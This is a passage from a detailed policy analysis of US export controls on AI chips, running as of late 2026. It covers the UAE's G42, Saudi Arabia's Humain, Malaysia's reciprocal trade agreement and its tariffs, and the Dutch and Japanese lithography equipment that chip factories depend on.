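The remote-access rule most constrains whom a country's data centres may serve. A Malaysian operator can no longer rent large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips to a Chinese developer without BIS's permission, even if Malaysian law allows it. BIS can enforce both this rule and the duty to check who owns each tenant against the operator without the Malaysian government's consent.

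The rule also affects who owns the data centres. Because American companies are exempt from the licences for the five countries, a government that wants computing power quickly has a reason to invite Amazon or Google instead of backing a domestic company. Telephone companies, research institutes and national AI projects that want their own chips have to wait for licences. In Stauffacher's terms, the rule limits infrastructure sovereignty and, less directly, capability sovereignty, since a country can train a model on rented American machines but then depends on the company that owns them.

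BIS considers a government's enforcement when it decides on licences, which puts more pressure on export control and disclosure laws than on other national legislation. This effect is still mostly a forecast. Malaysia's planned disclosure law may be an example, but no government had changed its statutes in response two and a half weeks after the rule took effect.

The rule sets no requirements for how safely a model is built. A company from India or France could rent 50,000 chips in Johor, train a frontier model, skip every test for dangerous abilities and release the model to the public without breaching the rule, so long as it did no work for a listed company. How strictly Malaysia regulated that developer would make no difference under the rule's stated criteria for a licence, which concern US national security and foreign policy, the country's export controls and its cooperation with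 BIS. The Diffusion Rule came slightly closer to addressing safety, since it would have made trusted data centres protect their machines and restricted the movement of the most powerful closed models, but it did not require anyone to test those models. BIS already decides each application case by case, so it could in principle make testing a condition of a licence, but it would then be requiring more of a developer in Johor than federal law requires of one in California.

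## The United Arab Emirates' access to US chips

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has negotiated its own terms with Washington instead of relying on the general US licence rules. This small Gulf state has plenty of money and energy and wants to host some of the world's largest AI data centres, but it has to buy the chips abroad. Most of the US conditions apply to G42, an Abu Dhabi company that builds data centres and sells cloud computing. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. A US demand on G42 is therefore close to a demand on the state, unlike a demand on a data centre operator in Johor.

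### Chinese equipment and the Microsoft deal

G42 used to work with Huawei, a Chinese company that runs data centres and designs AI chips. In October 2023 the United States began requiring licences to export advanced chips to companies in parts of the Middle East, because it feared Chinese firms would obtain them there, according to Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East*. The next month G42 cut business ties with Chinese firms, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025).

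In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* reports that G42's promise to divest from Huawei cleared the way for the investment. Around the same time, G42 told US lawmakers that it would stop buying Chinese equipment and sell its stakes in Chinese companies. It also obtained licences for Nvidia chips from the Biden administration.

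The UAE also signed an "intergovernmental assurance agreement". Talal Al Kaissi, who runs G42's cloud subsidiary Core42, says the agreement led to the company's compliance system and the US government and Microsoft heavily influenced the system's design (The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026)). The agreement's text does not appear to be public, so it is hard to tell which duties fall on the Emirati government and which on G42.

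G42's break with China is the best evidence in this case that American conditions changed anyone's conduct. The company had been buying from Huawei, and it reversed course within weeks of the new licence requirement. It may also have wanted Microsoft's money and customers, but it could hardly have had those while keeping Huawei. The change was limited to G42's choice of suppliers and partners. The UAE as a whole went on doing business with both powers, and the business publication EnterpriseAM notes that two of Abu Dhabi's state investment funds, Adia and Mubadala, still invest in China.

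### G42's compliance system

In a statement about its chip approval, G42 (2025) described its Regulated Technology Environment as a technology and compliance framework, approved under BIS guidelines, that governs how the company uses the chips. Al Kaissi divides it into physical measures, which stop people from carrying chips away, and "logical" ones, which control who can use the machines remotely.

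Semafor reports that G42 locks down its data centres and uses only Western hardware in them, to avoid hidden Chinese access. It encrypts the computing systems to the US government standard FIPS 140-2. It also physically separates them from the cameras and cooling equipment, so that an attacker who breaks into a thermostat cannot use it to reach the servers.

In February 2026 G42 announced plans for a stricter version. Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, described the plans to a congressional committee, according to *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026). G42 would verify its end users and track chips cryptographically, which generally means confirming the identity of each piece of hardware with a digital signature that is hard to forge. It would also build a "common operating picture" so that US officials could check that nobody was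 gaining improper access to its clusters.

Although Helberg called the plan voluntary, G42 had a strong reason to please the licensing office when it made the offer, three months before the UAE announced its first chip deliveries under the new partnership. If the plan works as he described, the United States would be able to continuously see inside a foreign company's data centres, which is an unusually direct form of Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect.

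Almost all public information about the system comes from G42 or from officials who support the exports. Neither seems to have explained what would count as a breach or what the penalty would be. The published terms cover theft, diversion and unauthorised access, but do not require anyone to test the models that customers train on the chips.

### The wait for chips

President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, and the two governments announced a technology partnership and a joint AI campus that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power. The UAE had already pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. The partnership did not itself authorise any chip exports, and the licences came months later.

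The United States issued the first export licenses in October 2025, after the UAE agreed to make matching investments in the United States. Semafor, citing Bloomberg, reported that the licenses covered only American companies operating in the UAE, such as Oracle, and excluded G42. Even the American companies faced what Microsoft's Brad Smith called "very strict conditions".

On 19 November, the Commerce Department announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's most advanced chips. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS would monitor them continuously. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, promised that the company would match in the United States whatever it built in the UAE. The Emirati ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba,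 pointed to his country's investments in American data centres, energy, chip factories and critical minerals, according to Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42* (2025).

The approval was large, but small beside the UAE's plans. G42 is building a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE for OpenAI as part of the campus. If each GB300 needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling, then 35,000 of them need

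35,000 × 2 kW = 70 megawatts,

or 7 percent of that cluster. Filling the rest would take either many more licences for G42 or chips that American companies imported under their own. The United States therefore kept most of its leverage after it said yes.

In May 2026, a year after the partnership began, Otaiba announced that the first Nvidia chips had arrived. These were presumably the first under the new approvals, since G42 had already held licences under Biden. He said the UAE was "all-in on American tech" and was not hedging or diversifying.

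The investment promises are weaker evidence of changed conduct than the break with Huawei. Emirati funds already invested heavily in the United States and might have spent much of the $1.4 trillion there anyway. G42's American data centres are more concrete evidence. According to EnterpriseAM, Core42 is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis. Those two sites will total 80 megawatts. G42 has others in the country, but it would need far more capacity there to match a gigawatt in Abu Dhabi.

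### What the July 2026 rule changed

On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which contains Washington's closest export control partners, including South Korea, India and many European countries. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), also took the country off two lists of destinations that raise concerns about chemical, biological and missile technology.

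BIS kept the licence requirement for AI chips going to the UAE, except for recipients it had approved by name or category. For any other country, joining A:5 would have removed the requirement, because BIS was not enforcing it for members of that group. The rule also made a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, which covers certain military, space and industrial goods, available to approved recipients only.

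| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | Strategic Trade Authorization | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Yes | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence | No | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | Licence, which BIS "intends to favorably review" | No | Not applicable |
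| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Licence, unless BIS approves them | Only if BIS approves them | Not applicable |

A company that wants to join the approved list can apply to BIS. The commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. Approval does not cancel the separate US controls on dangerous uses and users, so G42 is still prohibited from passing its chips to a barred Chinese company. The rule also benefited the UAE by reducing some of the compulsory filings with the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States, according to Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026).

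BIS gave several reasons for the change, including the UAE's export controls, its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States, and its help in the American war against Iran. According to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, the UAE helped by conducting dozens of airstrikes, intercepting hundreds of missiles and keeping oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. After the war began, Emirati officials asked the White House directly for the new status. They cited India, whose trade privileges had improved after it became a Major Defense Partner of the United States in 2016.

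The promise of chips does not seem to have brought the UAE into the war. Emirati officials had lobbied Washington against starting it, and changed their position after Iran's drones hit their country. The chips were a reward for a decision the UAE had strong reasons to make anyway, so its part in the fighting is weak evidence about how strongly chip licences bind states. Its part in the fighting does help explain why the rule was far more generous than anything G42 had earned through its security measures in the previous two years.

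Critics suspect that an investment in a Trump family company influenced the rule. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the family had recently started. Trump later reported receiving $263 million from the sale. The White House denies any conflict of interest, and Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that he had not discussed the UAE's chips with the family or the company's executives. Nobody has shown publicly that the investment affected the rule. If it did, the UAE's access would depend more on one president than its new legal status suggests.

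### Must G42 become American?

The rule treats G42 and Core42 differently from every other approved recipient. In the preamble, which explains the rule, BIS says that if the two "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply to keep their approved status. BIS did not define that term. American export control specialists told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such language and did not know whether to take it seriously.

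G42 could perhaps satisfy the clause by registering in an American state, which would take little more than paperwork, or by placing its most sensitive operations under a separate American board. Or it might have to move its headquarters or sell a majority of its shares to Americans. The wording is odd because BIS usually asks where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, and the same rule describes Microsoft and the other seven as "U.S.-headquartered".

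The preamble also fits poorly with the binding text. Under a note in that text, the authorisation for G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The note does not mention becoming American. On a literal reading, G42 would lose its licence-free access in April if BIS did nothing, even if it had sold itself to American investors in March, and would keep that access if BIS extended the date, even if it were still Emirati.

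If the authorisation lapsed, G42 would have to apply for licences again, as it did in 2025. The note does not require it to give up chips it already has. The immediate penalty would therefore be delay and uncertainty, which can seriously harm a company with a gigawatt of computing power to install but are much milder than an embargo.

It is also unclear who proposed the clause. According to the Hindustan Times, in the months before the rule Emirati officials had told the Americans that G42 planned to become a US company, mostly owned by US investors. BIS may have written an Emirati offer into the rule and added a date. Even so, Abu Dhabi had probably made the offer to get chips, since it had spent years presenting G42 as a national champion. EnterpriseAM cites a Bloomberg report from September that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. G42 has said only that it keeps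 its options under review and will comply with all applicable requirements.

Becoming an American company would damage part of G42's business. G42 offers governments and other customers in the Middle East and Africa "sovereign AI", letting them use its computing power while keeping legal and political control of their data. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American law enforcement demand data from American companies wherever they store it. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that US ownership would "fatally compromise" the sales pitch. Semafor traces G42's interest in secure systems partly to the CLOUD Act, which the UAE saw as a threat to control over its own data.

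### The effect of the November rule

BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access to chips seems not to have changed the April deadline. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that the UAE keeps its own treatment under the July rule. Neither that law firm nor Holland & Knight mentions a new date or a definition of a US company.

The November rule may also have fixed an inconsistency in the regulations. In July BIS added a list of approved recipients and authorised them to receive both of its classes of AI chip without a licence, but it wrote a matching exception into the licence requirement only for the less powerful class. Holland & Knight now describe a single licence requirement for the UAE that covers both classes, with an exception for approved recipients.

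But G42 must also observe a new worldwide limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies. The limit applies in Abu Dhabi as it does in Johor, and approved status does not override it. The threat to downgrade countries that tolerate evasion could hurt the UAE more than most, because it has only just gained a valuable status.

### Saudi Arabia's narrower licence

Saudi Arabia's Humain and the UAE's G42 have much the same need for chips, but the United States now treats them differently. In November 2025 Humain received the same allowance as G42. It had publicly promised not to buy Huawei equipment, and it accepted similar security and reporting conditions. Since then the UAE has gained a standing place in the US regulations, while Saudi Arabia still relies on a licence that the United States can revoke for a particular product or user.

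June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, suggested to EnterpriseAM several reasons for the gap. The UAE is a Major Defense Partner, a status it shares only with India, while Saudi Arabia is a Major Non-NATO Ally. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE, which may make it easier for Washington to judge compliance there. The UAE also agreed to its technology framework six months before Saudi Arabia signed its own. The two countries differ less clearly in their links with China, since Emirati funds invest in China and Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since 2023.

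Dependence on American chips therefore cannot explain the difference. The UAE seems to have got more because it had more to offer, particularly in the war. However, the Commerce Department did not ask Humain to become American in its statement on the company, so the company with better access is also the one facing questions about its ownership.

### Dependence or a good bargain?

One interpretation is that the UAE's dependence on US chips has grown until it threatens Emirati ownership of G42, a national champion. The United States first wanted G42 to give up Chinese suppliers, then wanted investment and closer monitoring, and has now raised the question of who owns the company. Each concession made the next one harder to refuse, because G42 had fewer alternatives. No rival yet matches Nvidia's best chips for training. G42 has pursued AMD and Qualcomm as additional suppliers, but their chips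 need the same US approvals.

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute takes the opposite view. He told EnterpriseAM that the Gulf states gain autonomy over time by making themselves part of America's computing network. The United States needs places with spare power where its companies can build quickly, and the war has made its military bases in the UAE more important. The UAE has also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip and AI supply chains. Emirati investors own stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and G42's shareholders include Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake. Both firms have influence in Washington and would lose money if G42 stopped receiving chips.

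In the compliance formula, these ties mainly reduce the probability that the United States will cut the UAE off. They do little to reduce the UAE's loss if that happened, and each new data centre full of Nvidia chips increases that loss. G42's sites in the United States would reduce it slightly because they need no export licence, but they are also under American jurisdiction. If autonomy means being able to manage without the United States, the UAE has less of it than in 2023, but it has gained influence over how the United States uses its power.

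The claim that the UAE obtained better terms than most allies is also only partly right. It did better than Saudi Arabia, and its A:5 status puts it in a group that does not include Israel. But a company in Germany or South Korea can buy AI chips without being on an approved list, while most Emirati companies still need licences. Even the comparison with Malaysia is mixed. G42, unlike Malaysian companies, can import chips freely, but the licence exemption for American companies covers all of them in Malaysia and only those approved by BIS in the UAE. A small American cloud company might therefore find it easier to equip a data centre in Johor than in Abu Dhabi.

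Whether the UAE sells G42 to American owners will depend largely on how likely it thinks the US is to refuse it chips. Suppose that losing American chips would cost the UAE $4 billion a year for three years, or $12 billion in all, and that it values control of G42 at $5 billion. If it puts the chance of losing the chips at 0.3 if it keeps G42 and 0.1 if it sells, selling reduces the expected loss by (0.3 − 0.1) × $12 billion = $2.4 billion, which is less than the value of control and so doesn't justify a sale. If the chance of losing the chips while keeping G42 rose to 0.6, selling would reduce the expected loss by $6 billion, and the UAE should sell.

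For now the lower chance looks more realistic. Stopping the chips would hurt US companies, and G42 can apply for renewal without changing owners. Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its status without restructuring G42. She thinks the ambiguity will last as long as Washington sees "commercial interest without evidence of risk". The main uncertainty is political. Democratic lawmakers promised to investigate the World Liberty investment if they won Congress, and they take control of both houses in January 2027, three months before the deadline. Soliman doubts that they would reverse the policy, but an investigation could make BIS less willing to renew quietly.

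The United States has clearly changed G42's choice of suppliers and has probably changed how closely the company lets outsiders monitor its machines, but it has not yet changed who owns G42. A sale to American investors before April would be strong evidence that chip licences can change a company's ownership, particularly if Tahnoon lost control of the board. If G42 merely registered an office in Delaware, or BIS extended the deadline without asking for anything in return, the clause would look more like a bargaining device that the UAE could resist.

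## Malaysia's promise to follow US export controls

Malaysia promised to follow US export controls in general, mainly to get lower tariffs on its exports. This promise is broader than the concessions the UAE made to get chips. It is part of the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which President Trump and Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, signed in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Malaysia has not ratified the agreement. Its trade minister declared it "null and void" in March 2026, but by November he was citing it to argue for lower tariffs.

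### What Malaysia agreed to do

Article 5.2 of The White House's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) matters most for AI. In it, Malaysia agrees to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States". Unilateral controls are those that Washington adopted alone, such as the chip rules, rather than through a group of exporting states. Malaysia must also stop its companies from "backfilling", or selling customers what American companies may not sell them.

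The United States already claims authority over advanced chips in Malaysia under the foreign direct product rule. Under Article 5.2, Malaysian officials would help enforce the controls, and they can search a warehouse in Penang, which BIS cannot do on its own authority. The article's ban on backfilling could also cover goods outside BIS's jurisdiction, such as equipment that a Malaysian company made without American technology.

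"In force" could mean the controls that existed in October 2025 or whatever controls exist at any given time. On the second reading, Malaysia agreed to follow rules that the United States had not yet written, including the November 2026 licences for AI chips.

Article 5.2 also commits Malaysia to cooperate in restricting its nationals' dealings with people and companies on US blacklists, and to explore screening foreign investment for security risks. In return, the United States promised only that it "may" take Malaysia's cooperation into account when it administers its own export controls. A year later, BIS put Malaysia on its list of five countries that need licences for AI chips.

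Under Article 5.1, the United States intends to notify Malaysia when it restricts imports of goods or services from a third country and considers the restriction relevant to its economic or national security. Malaysia must then adopt a measure "with equivalent restrictive effect" or agree on a timeline with the United States. For example, if Washington put a heavy tariff on Chinese servers for security reasons and notified Malaysia, Malaysia might have to make the same servers more expensive for its own data centres.

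Two further clauses concern Malaysia's agreements with other countries. Under Article 3.3, Malaysia must consult the United States before entering a new digital trade agreement that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". Under Article 5.3, the United States may terminate its own agreement with Malaysia and restore the April 2025 tariff rate if Malaysia makes a new free trade or preferential economic agreement that raises the same concern and consultations fail.

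Article 3.4 comes closest to limiting how Malaysia regulates AI developers. It bars Malaysia from requiring American companies to hand over source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business. A regulator can still demand source code or an algorithm for a specific investigation or inspection, so Malaysia could examine a model after an accident. But it probably could not make every American developer deposit its code and weights before launch. None of these clauses requires Malaysia or its companies to test AI models for safety.

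The agreement has no court or panel to settle disputes. Under Article 7.4, a government that believes the other has broken the agreement may act under its own law, after consulting "when practicable". The same article also allows each side to impose additional tariffs for reasons such as unfair trade or national security. Malaysia could therefore keep every promise and still face a new tariff, which weakens its incentive to comply. Article 7.5 lets either side leave with 180 days' notice.

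### The dispute over sovereignty

Former prime minister Mahathir Mohamad complained, "We surrendered our independence", according to a headline in The Rakyat Post's *US Hits 15% Tariff* (2026). Other critics argued that the agreement would make Malaysia enforce US sanctions and let Washington veto Malaysian trade deals.

Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, replied in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) that Malaysia would act only under its own laws, only on shared concerns and only on an appropriate timeline. The chairman of ISIS Malaysia, a think tank in Kuala Lumpur, defended the agreement on similar grounds in *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (Abdullah, 2025), arguing that "Consultation is conversation, not consent."

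The defenders are right about digital trade agreements. Article 3.3 requires Malaysia to consult, after which it may sign whatever it likes. Article 5.3 is closer to a veto because it attaches a tariff to a choice the United States opposes. But the United States could already leave the agreement under Article 7.5 and raise tariffs under Article 7.4, so Article 5.3 mostly gives notice of a threat it could make without that article.

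Their case is weaker on Article 5.1. MITI claims that the two governments must hold discussions before deciding on action, but the article contains no such step. The United States sends a notice, and Malaysia either acts or agrees to a timeline. Because both sides must accept the timeline, Malaysia can hold out for a later date, but Washington can reject one it thinks is too late.

The best argument for Malaysia's discretion is that its measures are supposed to address a "shared" economic or security concern. If Malaysia received a notice about Chinese steel, it could reply that the problem is America's alone. A US official could answer that "shared" only describes the purpose of the measures, since Washington's judgement of its own security triggers the process. No court can choose between these readings, so each government would act on its own reading, and the United States has larger tariffs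 with which to enforce its view.

The defence fails on Article 5.2. The ministry describes the article as a promise to cooperate on sensitive technology, and leaves out the commitment to align with all unilateral US controls. Abdullah mentions the commitment, but argues that Malaysia keeps its discretion because it will act "through its domestic regulatory process". The more natural reading is that Malaysia must align but may choose which of its laws to use. The article's next paragraph, on blacklisted companies, supports this reading. It requires Malaysia to cooperate only in a manner "consistent with applicable requirements of domestic laws and regulations", a real limit that is missing from the commitment on export controls.

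Cambodia signed a similar agreement on the same day but got softer terms on export controls. Article 5.2 of its agreement, as reproduced in WTI's *Cambodia*, calls for Cambodia to align with "relevant" US export controls "on a case-by-case basis", in response to US requests. Article 5.1 requires only measures that do not infringe Cambodia's "sovereign interests". Malaysia's agreement lacks such wording.

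The critics nevertheless exaggerate when they call the agreement a surrender of independence. No American official could change a Malaysian statute, and Malaysia's parliament could refuse to. Tengku Zafrul Aziz, the minister who negotiated the agreement, reminded critics that Malaysia could terminate it. Malaysia's formal sovereignty was never in much danger, but whether the country could afford to exercise it depended on the tariffs.

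### What the tariff relief was worth

Trump announced a 24 percent "reciprocal" tariff on Malaysian goods in April 2025 and cut it to 19 percent in August, after talks that led to the agreement. (Some accounts give the original rate as 47 percent, but the ministry uses 24.) The agreement kept the rate at 19 percent but removed the tariff on 1,711 categories of goods. These made up about 12 percent of Malaysia's exports to the United States, according to Fulcrum's *Malaysia-US Agreement on Reciprocal Tariffs*, by the economist Tham Siew Yean.

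A rough calculation shows the scale. Malaysia exported RM198.65 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, by the ministry's figures. Semiconductors, which the reciprocal tariffs did not cover, accounted for RM56.2 billion of that. The goods with the new zero rate were worth about RM23.8 billion, which leaves RM118.6 billion of goods paying 19 percent instead of 24. If trade stayed the same, the annual saving would be

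5% × RM118.6 billion + 24% × RM23.8 billion ≈ RM11.6 billion,

or about $2.8 billion. Malaysia's own gain would be smaller, because American importers pay the tariff and pass only part of it back to their suppliers. Some of the zero-rated goods, such as pharmaceuticals, may also have been exempt already. On the other hand, the ministry feared that refusing to sign would bring a rate well above 24 percent, and it worried about separate tariffs on semiconductors.

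Malaysia received much of this benefit before doing anything in return. It was already paying the 19 percent rate when it signed, and kept that rate for months without ratifying. In December 2025 the new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, signalled that he wanted to renegotiate, and Anwar did the same in January. The promise was therefore under strain while the tariff threat behind it was still in place.

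### The ruling that removed the reward

On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, by six votes to three, that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 does not allow a president to impose tariffs. Trump had imposed the reciprocal tariffs under that act. He replaced them with a temporary 10 percent tariff on all countries under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which limits such tariffs to 150 days unless Congress extends them.

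Countries that had signed agreements now faced the same basic rate as countries that had not. The ruling also removed the specific penalty in Article 5.3, since the United States could no longer lawfully restore the April 2025 rate. In the compliance formula, Malaysia's immediate loss from abandoning the agreement fell to almost nothing, although the United States could still find other legal grounds for tariffs.

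Johari acted on this within a month. In mid-March he said of the agreement, "It is not on hold. It is no longer there, it's null and void," according to The New Indian Express' *Malaysia exits US reciprocal trade deal after Supreme Court ruling*. The next day he appeared to retreat, saying Malaysia had not heard from the United States about cancelling the agreement.

The New Indian Express reported that Malaysia had withdrawn, and Stock's *Malaysia and the United States* described a formal exit. Neither mentions the written notice that Article 7.5 requires. If Malaysia had given notice when Johari spoke, its exit would have taken effect by mid-September, yet in November both governments were still treating the agreement as relevant. The agreement had also never entered into force. It was to do so 60 days after both governments had certified in writing that their legal procedures were complete,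 or on another date they agreed on. Malaysia could have announced that it would not ratify, but it has not clearly done that either.

According to Fulcrum, the ruling probably did not end the whole agreement, because the security clauses did not depend on the 1977 act. Washington could in principle replace the unlawful tariffs with lawful ones and keep everything else. Malaysia could answer that it had bargained for a particular tariff rate.

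### How the agreement regained some force

The United States soon began using Section 301 of the Trade Act, which lets it respond to foreign practices it finds unreasonable, to rebuild its tariffs. In March it opened investigations into forced labour in 60 economies and excess manufacturing capacity in 16, and Malaysia was in both groups.

| Date | US tariff on most Malaysian goods | Legal basis |
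|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 24 percent announced | 1977 emergency powers act |
| August 2025 | 19 percent | The same act |
| 24 February 2026 | 10 percent, as for all countries | Section 122, for up to 150 days |
| 24 July 2026 | 10 percent | Section 301, over forced labour |
| Proposed for 2027 | Up to 18 percent, or up to 25 percent if Washington is dissatisfied | Section 301, over excess capacity as well |

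The July tariffs restored a small advantage for Malaysia, Indonesia and Cambodia, which paid 10 percent while Thailand, Vietnam, Singapore and the Philippines paid 12.5 percent (Yusof, 2026, *Why Malaysia's 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived*). Malaysia's lower rate depends on its promised labour reforms. Malaysiakini's *Forced labour* (2026) reported that Malaysia had two years to meet its commitments, the same period that Article 2.9 of the agreement allows for a ban on imports made with forced labour. Malaysia's tariff was therefore affected by a commitment it had never ratified.

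The larger threat came on 25 November, when the US Trade Representative (USTR), the office that negotiates American trade deals, announced its findings on excess capacity and proposed a tariff of up to 18 percent on Malaysian goods. It would consider up to 25 percent if it found the consultations with Malaysia, or Malaysia's commitments under the agreement, unsatisfactory, according to Malaysiakini's *US proposes tariffs of up to 18pct on Malaysian goods*. Both rates include the 10 percent that Malaysia already pays. Johari says the assessment leaves out semiconductors for now. On the rest of Malaysia's 2024 exports, the seven-point difference between the two rates comes to about RM10 billion a year before other exemptions, which is close to the value of the original relief.

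Johari now relies on the deal he had declared void. By his account in The Straits Times' *Malaysia to seek 19% tariff ceiling in US talks until Q1 2027*, he told the Americans that Malaysia had signed first and that they owed it the promised 19 percent rate. The main proposal is already below that ceiling, so his argument matters mainly against the 25 percent alternative. In VietnamPlus' *Malaysia steps up tariff talks with US to cap duties at 19%*, economist Geoffrey Williams confirms that the agreement is still unratified.

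As of early December 2026, the agreement is not in force, but each government judges the other by it. Its practical effect depends on what the United States decides after hearings that begin on 25 January 2027.

That effect may not extend to export controls. USTR's complaints about Malaysia concern industrial plans, subsidised lending, labour protections, and the handling of goods and investment from economies that Washington considers non-market. Malaysia's ministry has already promised to review imports from third countries, which resembles what Article 5.1 was meant to achieve. USTR could also count Article 5.2 among the commitments it finds unsatisfactory, but none of its reported findings is about chips. Malaysia might therefore satisfy Washington on steel and labour without doing anything more about AI.

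### Cambodia, which kept to its agreement

Williams blames Malaysia's weaker position on its retreat from trade liberalisation after the ruling. Cambodia is a rough check on this explanation, because it signed on the same day and never disowned its agreement. In July 2026 its deputy prime minister, Sun Chanthol, still presented the agreement as an achievement that made Cambodia the first in the region to conclude such a pact, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia, U.S. Discuss Trade and Investment Cooperation* (2026). Johari makes the same claim for Malaysia.

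Cambodia has not received lower tariffs than Malaysia for its loyalty. Both pay 10 percent. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *U.S. Trade Representative Issues Determination In Structural Excess Capacity Investigations* (2026) puts the main proposal for both at 18 percent, and National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* lists the same alternative rate of 25 percent for both. Both are also among four countries eligible for a zero tariff on set quantities of clothing made with American materials. Malaysia's outburst in March does not seem to have raised its headline tariff rates so far.

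A government comparing the two cases would find little reason to think that Washington rewards countries for keeping these agreements, or punishes loud complaints that stop short of formal withdrawal. The comparison is imperfect, because Cambodia had gone further than Malaysia by removing its tariffs on all American goods, while Malaysia had more to offer as a trading partner. The final rates could also still differ.

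The two countries differ more in how much the promise on export controls would require them to give up. Cambodia has no data centre industry like Johor's, so it would lose very little by following American chip rules, yet it got the looser wording.

### The chip permit of July 2025

Malaysia began controlling AI chips before it signed any agreement. On 14 July 2025 the trade ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia, or moving them through the country, would need a permit, effective immediately. Exporters also had to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The rule relied on the Strategic Trade Act of 2010, which already governed exports of sensitive technology and has a "catch-all" provision for goods not on the official control list.

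Three months before the agreement, the permit rule therefore already covered the most obvious part of what Article 5.2 would require for AI. Malaysia would have had this control even if the October talks had failed. Because the rule rests on a Malaysian statute, it did not lapse when Johari declared the agreement void.

But the rule does not show what Malaysia would have done without American pressure. A week earlier, Trump had threatened Malaysia with a 25 percent tariff, and the press reported that month on a draft US rule to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. The permit requirement covers only American chips, whereas a government worried chiefly about its own security would presumably want to control powerful chips from any country. Malaysia had its own reasons to act, including its reputation as a place to do business, but the rule's narrow scope suggests that officials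 wrote it largely to reassure Washington.

The permit probably changed Malaysia's policy, but the threat of tariffs and chip restrictions caused that change, not the treaty. The permit's effect on conduct is less certain, since Johari has acknowledged re-exports. The permit also did not cover remote access.

A Malaysian law that adopted other US controls, such as those on chipmaking equipment, or barred dealings with companies on American blacklists would be stronger evidence that the agreement itself had an effect. Malaysia had passed no such law by late November 2026. Even its planned advisory on blacklisted companies came after BIS's new licences, and more than a year after Malaysia signed Article 5.2.

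## Dutch and Japanese chip machinery and the Pax Silica group

A chip licence gives the United States leverage over Malaysia or the UAE only while nobody else can supply comparable chips. That depends partly on what two allied governments, the Dutch and the Japanese, let their companies sell, because those companies make many of the machines that chip factories need. If Chinese factories could buy those machines freely, China could make more advanced AI chips for itself and eventually for customers the United States had refused.

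### Why the machines matter

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers, and shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nanometres. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, sharpen the image by putting a film of water between the lens and the wafer. A factory can print still finer patterns with them by exposing each layer several times, although this is slower and ruins more chips. Chinese companies have made fairly advanced chips this way, so the older machines matter for AI too.

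Nikon of Japan is the only other maker of immersion machines. Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the equipment that coats wafers with light-sensitive chemicals for EUV printing. Lasertec, also Japanese, makes the tools that inspect EUV masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern. American companies lead in several other steps, such as etching. A factory needs all of these machines, so each of the three countries can hold up production. But where their products compete, a gap in one country's controls lets its companies take the sales that the others have given up.

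The machines also need regular maintenance. More than 300 ASML systems operate in China, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), and without ASML's engineers the factories' output of working chips would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. Two Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on servicing would hurt them much sooner than a ban on sales.

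### The Dutch controls, 2019 to 2025

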